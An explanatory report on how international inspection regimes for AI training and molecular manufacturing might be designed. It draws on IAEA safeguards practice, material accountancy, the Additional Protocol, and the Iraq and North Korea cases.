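# Design principles for international inspections of AI and nanotechnology development

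## What an inspection regime does, and what it would inspect

An international inspection regime lets outsiders enter a state's facilities to check that the state is keeping a rule it has agreed to. The best-known is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material in civilian plants does not go into weapons. Researchers have proposed similar checks for advanced artificial intelligence and for molecular manufacturing, a speculative branch of nanotechnology. As of December 2026, no inspection regime exists for either technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) still treats arrangements acceptable to both countries as a matter for further research and testing.

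Inspection is one part of verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research center VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether the parties are complying with an agreement. Verification can catch violators, deter would-be violators, and let honest states show that they are complying. The handbook's standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to act, rather than certainty, which no system reaches.

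### The six parts of a regime

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To train a model, computers work through an enormous number of examples and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number measures the size of the training run. Real proposals look much like this one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds four that name a hard cap, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

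The rest of an inspection regime depends on how the parties write the rule. A complete ban is nearly always easier to check than a limit, because under a ban any presence of the forbidden thing is a violation. UNIDIR gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, whose negotiators chose a complete ban partly because it was easier to verify than a small permitted number. The training cap is a limit, so finding a hall full of AI chips in use does not by itself show a violation.

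The state then submits a declaration of its sites, equipment and activities, which gives inspectors definite claims to check. Under the cap, each state might list its large data centers, the chips in each one, and every big training run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a milder US-China agreement, in which states may train what they like above a threshold if they announce it first and accept monitoring. National law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories.

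Inspectors need access to check compliance, and the parties have to settle who may enter, where, and at what notice. A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site that requires no suspicion of a violation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place where another party suspects one. Either kind may expose secrets unrelated to the rule, so treaties often provide for managed access, in which the host covers equipment with shrouds, switches off certain computers, or admits inspectors only to areas picked at random. Daley doubts that such arrangements can ever fully separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. In AI the secrets are unusually valuable, since a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

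Once inside, inspectors could count chips, read power meters, or repeat part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the declared result. Measurement is the least mature part of any AI inspection regime. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* records much wider disagreement about building the checks into the hardware, with expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. That is plausible, but physical access has drawbacks. *Hardware-Level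 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. If inspectors visited once a year, for example, a month-long training run could start and finish between visits.

An international agency may collect the evidence, but states have the final responsibility for judging compliance, according to *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts. In making that judgment, states must decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismologists had derived neither number, and Daley describes both as political judgments about tolerable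 uncertainty. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

The last part of an inspection regime is the response to what inspectors find. The United Nations panel separates inadvertent violations, where advice and help may be enough, from deliberate ones, which can go as far as the Security Council. Many findings will be ambiguous. For these, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest escalating steps: asking for clarification, investigating the specific point, demanding more intrusive checks in one place, demanding a temporary pause of the computers in question, and finally imposing partial penalties. They also suggest that parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate; otherwise, a violator's best move would be to refuse inspectors access.

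### What a large training run leaves behind

A training cap is a plausible candidate for inspection because large training runs can't be done on a laptop. They need many AI chips, which are specialized processors that do the arithmetic of AI far faster than ordinary ones. These chips are wired together in groups called clusters. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling.

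Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost and carry out in a pocket. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for building verification around computing power: advanced AI requires it, large amounts of it are detectable, suppliers can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and few companies control it. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to manufacture the chips. In principle, then, inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

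The visibility of a violation would depend on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in "H100-equivalents", a common unit based on an Nvidia chip. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The table combines their power and cooling figures with training times based on this rough assumption.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
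|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years | 800 years |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because of its cooling. The computers fit in about 2,000 square meters, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips looks like many other commercial buildings, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four misses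 are weak evidence for a precise cutoff, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better than the program did.

Together, the columns show that the size of site needed to break the rule depends heavily on the cap. Only a site large enough to stand out in satellite images could exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. If the cap were 10²⁵, a site of 1,000 chips could exceed it in ten months, using the sort of chillers found on hotel roofs. A violator might also split one run across several small sites. Harack and colleagues, who deliberately plan for bad cases, assume that this will reduce efficiency only slightly.

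Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a cap on computation meant to hold back a dangerous ability has to fall over time, toward amounts that are harder to detect. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime could hold back a particular ability indefinitely. Inspection would give more time to prepare defenses at the frontier.

### Dual-use equipment and undeclared sites

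AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and dangerous uses. The chips that train a model beyond the cap can also train permitted models and do inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Even a perfect count of chips therefore would not show whether anyone is exceeding the training cap. To check that, inspectors have to learn the workload, the computation the chips are carrying out, without seeing the model.

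A violator can get around the cap inside the buildings it has declared or outside them. Baker and colleagues break verification down accordingly. At declared clusters, inspectors have to establish that each reported computation really took place as reported, that it complied with the rule, and that the chips did no large unreported work besides. Beyond the declared clusters, they have to establish that there are no others big enough to matter, whether in a secret building or in a back room of a known data center. A rational violator will choose whichever route is least likely to lead to discovery, so the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports but only 20 percent of hidden clusters, the figure that counts is 20. (Small violations spread over several routes would complicate the sum.)

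Inspectors checking a declared site have an address, an inventory and a host with duties toward them. Before they can inspect an undeclared site, someone has to find it, perhaps through satellite images, electricity records, sales documents or a whistleblower. National technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence systems, matter most here because they work without the other side's consent. Inspectors can then test the suspicion with a challenge inspection. According to the United Nations panel, such an inspection is useful only if someone identifies the right place in time, the inspectors arrive before the evidence disappears, and the host lets them look properly.

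Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first as the cap is lowered. The research institute Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000. They write that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners actively conceal them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines heat, sound and imagery as ways to find clusters on the seabed, but notes that nobody has established whether such clusters could work at the scale of frontier training.

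### Ordinary nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing

"Nanotechnology" refers to two very different things. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the ordinary kind, which draws on chemistry, physics, biology and materials science to manipulate matter at the scale of atoms and molecules and make new materials and devices. Its products include coatings, composites and sensors, and chipmaking works at a similar scale. Some of this has military uses, and the Center mentions materials for nuclear weapons and sensors that could help monitor those weapons. But so many industries use this kind of nanotechnology that a regime covering all of it would have to inspect ordinary manufacturers such as paint factories.

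Inspection proposals address the risks of molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s. The fear is that a general-purpose factory, possibly one able to copy itself, could switch from making harmless goods to making weapons with a change of instructions. Such a factory would be dual-use in an extreme form, since the same machine and raw materials might serve both purposes. AI training is a reasonable candidate for inspection because engineers know how much power a cluster of 10,000 chips draws and what its cooling looks like. They have no comparable measurements for a molecular factory, because nobody has built one.

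### Evidence from neighboring cases

Neither field has an inspection regime to study, so a designer has to reason from similar cases. The IAEA has the longest record, including its written rules and the violations it caught and missed, but its inspectors track a material they can weigh and sample, which they couldn't do with a computation. Other arms control treaties show how much access rivals have granted each other around missiles, military bases and chemical plants, though the secrets at stake there were different. Past checks on exported computers involved more similar hardware, but they came from export controls, in which a supplier sets conditions on a sale, rather than from a treaty that binds both sides equally.

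Other evidence concerns the new technologies themselves but does not come from actual inspections. Mathematical models give exact answers about detection and deterrence, but for states much simpler than real ones. Engineering studies describe ways to inspect AI data centers using devices that mostly do not exist yet. Laboratory tests can show whether an instrument recognizes AI training under an experimenter's control, which is easier than recognizing training that a government is trying to disguise. Draft AI agreements record what their authors think states might accept. Studies of inspection for molecular manufacturing are the most indirect, because they deal with hypothetical factories.

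## The written rules of IAEA safeguards

The IAEA publishes the model agreements its inspectors work under, which set out what a state has to report and which places it has to open. The earliest rules covered single items, so a country that imported a reactor on condition of peaceful use put that reactor under safeguards, together with any plutonium made in it. Inspectors had no right to visit a second reactor that the country had built itself and supplied with its own fuel, unless the country volunteered it. The 1968 text of these rules appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

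The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, widened the coverage of safeguards. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, wherever it came from. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, set up a special committee to negotiate the terms (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The committee produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. An agreement that follows this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In 2024, 182 of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards had one, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

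Comprehensive safeguards agreements don't cover all nuclear material and activities. The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't apply to mines. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. It has to tell the IAEA how much material is involved and, as far as possible, for how long, but the agency receives no classified information about the military activity. An AI agreement that exempted military data centers would have the same gap.

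### State accounts, design information and strategic points

The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them. Each plant has one or more "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves and remains. The operator records every change. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, it must make a special report without delay. Inspectors therefore arrive with specific figures to check, and they take their own measurements as well as reading the operator's.

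This works best where the operator has its own reasons to keep good accounts. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces the methods back to West Valley, New York, where in 1969 the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, a chemical works that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. West Valley was a commercial business that settled accounts with its customers using a report on the material recovered. Electricity companies were already sending agents to watch the measurements and sometimes to analyze samples independently, and the IAEA's inspectors largely copied them. Cloud computing companies likewise meter their customers' use of chips to bill them, which might give AI inspectors a similar starting point, though a company that trains models on its own chips has no such customer to check its measurements.

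The state also provides design information about a plant's purpose, capacity, layout and flow of material. The IAEA uses this to choose "strategic points", the places where measurements, cameras and seals will together yield all the information it needs under normal conditions. Ehinger and Johnson write that states once had to submit the design questionnaire only six months before a plant started up, by which time the building was finished and any inspection equipment had to be fitted around it. The IAEA now asks for preliminary information as soon as a state decides to build.

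Two provisions protect secrets at this stage. A state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises and let the agency study them there. It can also ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out without watching the process. This second arrangement is relevant to AI, where the owner's main worry is what inspectors might learn about the model.

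The IAEA's model agreement allows three kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the state's first report and later changes; check material crossing the border | Places where the first report, or inspections connected with it, indicate nuclear material; notified places for transfers | One week; 24 hours for transfers |
| Routine | Compare reports with records; verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of material | Strategic points and records only | 24 hours for plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent, in processing plants and sealed stores; otherwise one week |
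| Special | Check a special report, or follow up when the state's information is inadequate | Additional places or information, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

The agency may also carry out some routine inspections unannounced, at times chosen by random sampling. Special inspections are the agreement's closest equivalent to a challenge inspection, but the IAEA starts them and needs the state's agreement for the extra access. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board and then to arbitration. If the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act at once.

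States can also reject a proposed inspector, although repeated refusals go to the Board. They can send an escort with the inspectors, but the escort must not delay the work. Inspectors may not operate any equipment themselves and must ask the operator to do it.

### Significant quantities and deadlines

The stated objective of IAEA safeguards is the timely detection of the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, which requires numerical definitions of both "significant" and "timely". The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount allows for unavoidable losses during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

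Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already set up secret workshops, rehearsed the process on substitute materials, and built and tested the rest of the bomb. It excludes the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The detection goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 edition.

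| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in fresh compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

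The IAEA's detection deadlines match the time needed to make bomb parts least closely for the materials that matter most. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the bomb parts in ten days, but the IAEA would still meet its goal if it noticed on day 30. The agency may also accept longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

The same reasoning gives an inspection interval for AI. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, monthly visits might be enough for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about a month to exceed the cap. A site ten times larger would need close to continuous monitoring. However, AI has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2040 as it was in 1972, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability.

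### Balancing the books on plutonium

Material accountancy is the core of safeguards, and it resembles a shop's stocktaking. The IAEA writes the material balance as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. MUF, "material unaccounted for", is the difference between the book inventory and what the operator finds.

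Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002) put the possible output of the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, Japan, at 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If a plant of about that size starts the year with 400 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, 500 kg should remain according to its books. If the operator measures only 470 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg, nearly four significant quantities.

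The material balance can't show whether anyone has taken the missing 30 kg, because a discrepancy of that size is within the expected measurement error. For reprocessing plants, the IAEA expects this error to have a standard deviation of 1 percent, which is 80 kg on 8,000 kg. Even if nothing had been taken, a plant would show a gain or loss of more than 80 kg in roughly a third of years.

The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of 5 percent or less, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the plant balances its material accounts once a year, inspectors can keep to a 5 percent rate only by raising an alarm when MUF exceeds about 132 kg. A state that diverts one significant quantity, 8 kg, raises the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Around 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs, would have to be missing for the chance of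 detection to reach 90 percent, the level the agency calls "high".

The difficulty at Rokkasho comes from the plant's size. Ehinger and Johnson describe a small German plant at Karlsruhe that produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. One percent of that is 3 kg, and under the same assumptions the same test would detect an 8 kg loss about 85 percent of the time. Instruments of the same quality would therefore give useful assurance at Karlsruhe but almost none at Rokkasho.

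More frequent material balances help. The large plant handles 667 kg in a month, so an error of 1 percent is under 7 kg, and the test would catch the removal of 8 kg in a single month about one time in three. But a patient violator could take 700 grams a month instead. Frequent balances are also hard to do well because some plutonium always remains in pipes, filters and tanks. Operators mostly estimate this "hold-up" from models, which are less certain than ordinary measurements, and they normally try to clear it out before a stocktaking.

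When nuclear material is held in countable units, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a problem to investigate. AI chips are also countable, so an inspector comparing serial numbers with a declared inventory would expect no discrepancy. This makes counting chips more like accounting for fuel assemblies than the harder task of accounting for bulk nuclear material.

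Accounting for what the chips have computed looks like the harder part. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running all year at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, performs about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A 1 percent error in that total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a training run above a cap of 10²⁵. Computation also leaves no material for inspectors to measure again at the end of the year, so they would depend on records made at the time or on repeating some of the work.

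### What seals, cameras and inspectors add

The model agreement makes accountancy the most important measure and adds "containment and surveillance", in practice mostly seals and cameras, to support it. A seal is a tag that shows whether someone has opened a container, door or reactor vessel. A camera records whether anything has moved. Both preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, although neither measures nuclear material. If a measured container has stayed shut, the old measurement still holds.

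Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuelings, and nobody can count the fuel in a running core. So IAEA inspectors check the rest of the inventory and rely on the seal they placed on the core earlier. They verify the core the next time the operator opens it.

Seals and cameras also make several ways of cheating harder. A state might replace missing fuel with dummies, falsify its records, or borrow material from another plant for an inspection. A data center operator could similarly fill racks with dead servers or truck in chips from another site just before a count. To counter borrowing, inspectors need seals that stay in place between visits, or visits to several sites at once. When a seal turns up broken or missing, they still can't tell whether the cause was theft or an accident. The IAEA lists a broken or missing seal as a possible anomaly, alongside tampering with its equipment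 and refusing access, and the state has to explain it.

At Karlsruhe, inspectors were also on duty or on call at all hours. Ehinger and Johnson report that the inspectors copied readings from the chart recorders on 25 tanks and repeatedly used them to settle discrepancies. The operator owned the recorders and could have tampered with them, but hiding one diversion would have required forging many consistent charts. The IAEA also learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, which left particles of undissolved fuel unmeasured and distorted the accounts. Inspectors could not have identified the cause from the ledger total alone.

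The agreement limits how much of this inspectors can do. For plants that process plutonium, the maximum routine effort is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the greater of the stock and the annual throughput in kilograms. An inspector-day is one person on site for up to eight hours. For 8,000 kg, the limit is about 2,680 inspector-days a year, or seven shifts a day, enough to keep two inspectors in the plant around the clock. Because the limit grows with the square root of E, a plant with 100 times as much plutonium is allowed only ten times as many inspector-days. States wanted protection from excessive inspection, but the resulting limit is tightest, relative to the amount of plutonium, at the large plants where the accounts are least able to reveal a loss.

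### The Additional Protocol

The rules described so far cover declared material and declared plants. The agreement gave the IAEA the right to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, including any that a state had hidden, but its routine inspectors could go only to the strategic points. The 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi enrichment program that inspectors at declared sites had not seen (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995, *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control*). The agency then looked for ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct.

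Some of the new measures fitted within the IAEA's existing powers. For the others, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997. The IAEA describes the protocol's main aim as providing assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state has to sign the protocol separately, and some never have. In 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements.

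The protocol first requires states to declare much more, including uranium mines, exempted material, certain nuclear waste, and exports of specified equipment and of materials such as heavy water and very pure graphite. They must also declare research on the fuel cycle, except for theoretical and basic scientific research. According to *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Congressional Research Service, 2017), states must also report their approved general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years. Much of this information concerns places that contain no plutonium or enriched uranium, but it lets the IAEA check declarations against each other. If one country declares that it has exported reactor-grade graphite, the IAEA can ask the importing country where the graphite went.

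For an AI agreement, the closest match would be declarations about chip factories, memory suppliers and planned data centers, as well as the clusters.

The second addition is "complementary access", which lets inspectors ask to enter a place to check that it contains no undeclared material or activity, or to resolve a question about the declaration. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, even for places the state has never declared. The minimum is two hours for certain visits within declared sites, where inspectors are typically already at work, and it can be less in exceptional circumstances. The state may ask for managed access to protect its secrets. If the state cannot open an undeclared place, it has to try to satisfy the agency at a neighboring place or by other means, so the right of entry is weaker than the notice period suggests.

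The 24-hour notice period also has to leave time for paperwork, because the IAEA notifies a government, which may not own the building. US law, in the text published by Counsel Stack, allows complementary access only after the government has given written notice to the owner, operator or occupant, as soon as possible after the IAEA notifies it. Most AI data centers in the United States belong to companies, so an AI agreement would need a similar law in place before the first inspection request.

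Short notice is tolerable in nuclear inspections partly because of environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories analyze the particles it collects. Handling uranium or plutonium spreads traces that are very hard to clean up completely, so some are likely to remain even if a violator has a day to move the equipment. Their composition can show whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Computers leave no comparable traces. Their heat disperses in minutes, and an operator can delete files and logs. With 24 hours' notice, the operator of a hidden cluster could stop the run and load an innocent workload, although moving 10,000 chips and their cooling towers would be much harder. Notice periods for AI inspections would have to depend on whether inspectors are looking for the hardware or for evidence of what it was doing.

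### Judging the whole state

Each year the IAEA draws conclusions about each state from the state's reports, inspectors' findings, and other information, including open sources and tips from other governments. It plans its work by listing "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. In one of the IAEA's examples, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly separates the plutonium in a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. The agency then sets detection targets for the steps and decides how often to inspect. The analysis considers a state's capabilities but not its intentions, which makes it easier to defend to a government that feels singled out.

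For a state with both agreements, the best result is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. In 2024 the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 eligible states. For another 61, it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities. The broader conclusion means that the agency looked at all the information available and found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, which is weaker than proof that there is none. The agency can then inspect some declared plants less, so a state that accepts wider access may see fewer routine visits.

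When the evidence is bad, the decision passes from the agency's staff to the Board. The Board can act on a finding that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even if it has not found that the state diverted anything. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. A state therefore can't escape consequences by keeping inspectors from learning enough to accuse it. Baker and colleagues use similar logic when they propose presuming a violation if a state refuses to cooperate.

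### Krawec's mapping to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sets aside the argument over whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI" and looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools, in both model development and computing hardware. It then assesses how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would be willing and able to adopt it, and whether it could start within a year or would take much longer. Three worked cases show the method.

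Krawec gives the IAEA's Open Source Information System the highest rating. Twice a day, the system searches the web for selected nuclear keywords, collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and tags them by country and facility. Software ranks the items by likely relevance, and an analyst confirms or discards each one. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day on this. A public AI version could gather model releases, patents and shipping data on chips. Krawec rates the feasibility of this version "high" because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

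Voluntary reporting is rated "medium". Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often than once a year. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities, risks and tests, and could add incident reports or detailed results from people hired to attack the model. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might persuade them to do so. But voluntary reporting would be somewhat weaker for AI than this comparison suggests. Inspectors can check a state's voluntary reports against its compulsory ones, and AI companies would have few compulsory reports to allow the same check.

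The physical inventory listing, an itemized account of all the nuclear material at a plant, is rated "low". Its AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in a data center. Krawec considers the idea sound but sees no organization with the power to demand such a list.

These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool today, without a treaty. Ranking the three tools by how much they would help catch a violator would nearly reverse the order. A public database can hold only what has become public, and a state hiding a cluster will try to keep all information about it secret. Every later count depends on the inventory list, which is rated low because it lacks legal authority. An inspection agreement would supply that authority, so anyone designing a regime for states that have signed one should rank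 the list first.

The ratings are also one analyst's judgment. Krawec reports no second rater, scoring formula or trial of any tool on a real data center, so another specialist could reasonably grade the tools differently. The ratings are more useful as a checklist for separating tools that depend on radioactivity from those that depend on paperwork. Many of the paperwork tools have a plausible AI version. Krawec's broader recommendation, to compare open sources, company disclosures and outside measurements with one another, is better supported than any single rating because the IAEA already works this way.

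## What IAEA safeguards have caught and missed

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations, a little over two visits per location. Its safeguards department has somewhat under 1,000 staff and a regular budget of about €150 million a year, plus voluntary contributions from governments. Closely monitoring one difficult state takes a noticeable share of this money. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its extra checks in Iran, under the Additional Protocol and a 2015 nuclear deal, at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million.

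Most safeguards work is uneventful. For 2025, the IAEA again reached its broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The agency could not draw any conclusion about the nuclear material Iran had previously declared at several plants.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements. Romania and Libya disclosed their own violations, Romania after a revolution and Libya after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran resisted, so their cases are better evidence of how inspection works against a state that is hiding something.

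### Iraq

Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors, and it was always there. Their agreement confined them to a few of the site's dozens of buildings. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at sites Iraq never declared, thousands of people were working on uranium enrichment and bomb design.

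Iraq also came close to diverting the fuel that inspectors were counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel and build a single bomb. Inspectors came that November and found the fuel intact. The Gulf War stopped the program two months later, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By the agency's estimates, a prepared state could turn such fuel into bomb parts within three months, so visits six months apart left more than enough time to do it between inspections.

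After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere without notice and take away documents. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Much of the early success came from governments' tips about where to look. In June 1991 one team reached a military base near Falluja, where guards blocked the gate while trucks left by another exit. The inspectors chased the trucks and photographed the enrichment equipment on them as soldiers fired warning shots. In September another team found papers on the bomb program in Baghdad. Troops surrounded the team in a parking lot for four days because it refused to return the papers.

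UNSCOM made its best discovery through import records. It learned that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, when its hospitals needed perhaps a few hundred kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for the rest, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological weapons agents. The same method could work for AI chips, which also come from a few suppliers who keep sales records, though a surplus of chips has many more innocent explanations than a surplus of growth medium.

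UNSCOM's dependence on national intelligence services eventually damaged it. Governments lent it staff, a U-2 spy plane and equipment for listening to the Iraqi units hiding weapons. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the listening operation to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership for its own purposes, and American officials confirmed parts of the story. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied for anyone. Its inspectors had left Iraq just before American and British bombing in December 1998, and they never returned. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

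Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. When they returned in November 2002, they had strong access rights and a decade of records. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and the American-led team that later searched the country concluded that the program had ended in 1991. The IAEA was right in 2003, but it had needed far greater powers than it had in the 1980s, when it missed a large Iraqi program.

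### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first declaration, it reported that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant and sent the samples to laboratories abroad.

The laboratories could date the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so a fresh batch starts with none, and the americium then builds up at a known rate. After *t* years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed is:

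1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

After plutonium is separated, its plutonium-241 decays into americium-241: 4.7 percent after one year, 9.2 percent after two and 13.5 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample should have given the same age. The samples gave several different ages, which pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same batch.

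This showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The amount could have been grams or enough for a bomb. Analyzing the waste from the earlier campaigns would probably have shown how much, and American satellite photographs showed two sites near Yongbyon where North Korea appeared to have stored and disguised that waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March announced that it was leaving the treaty.

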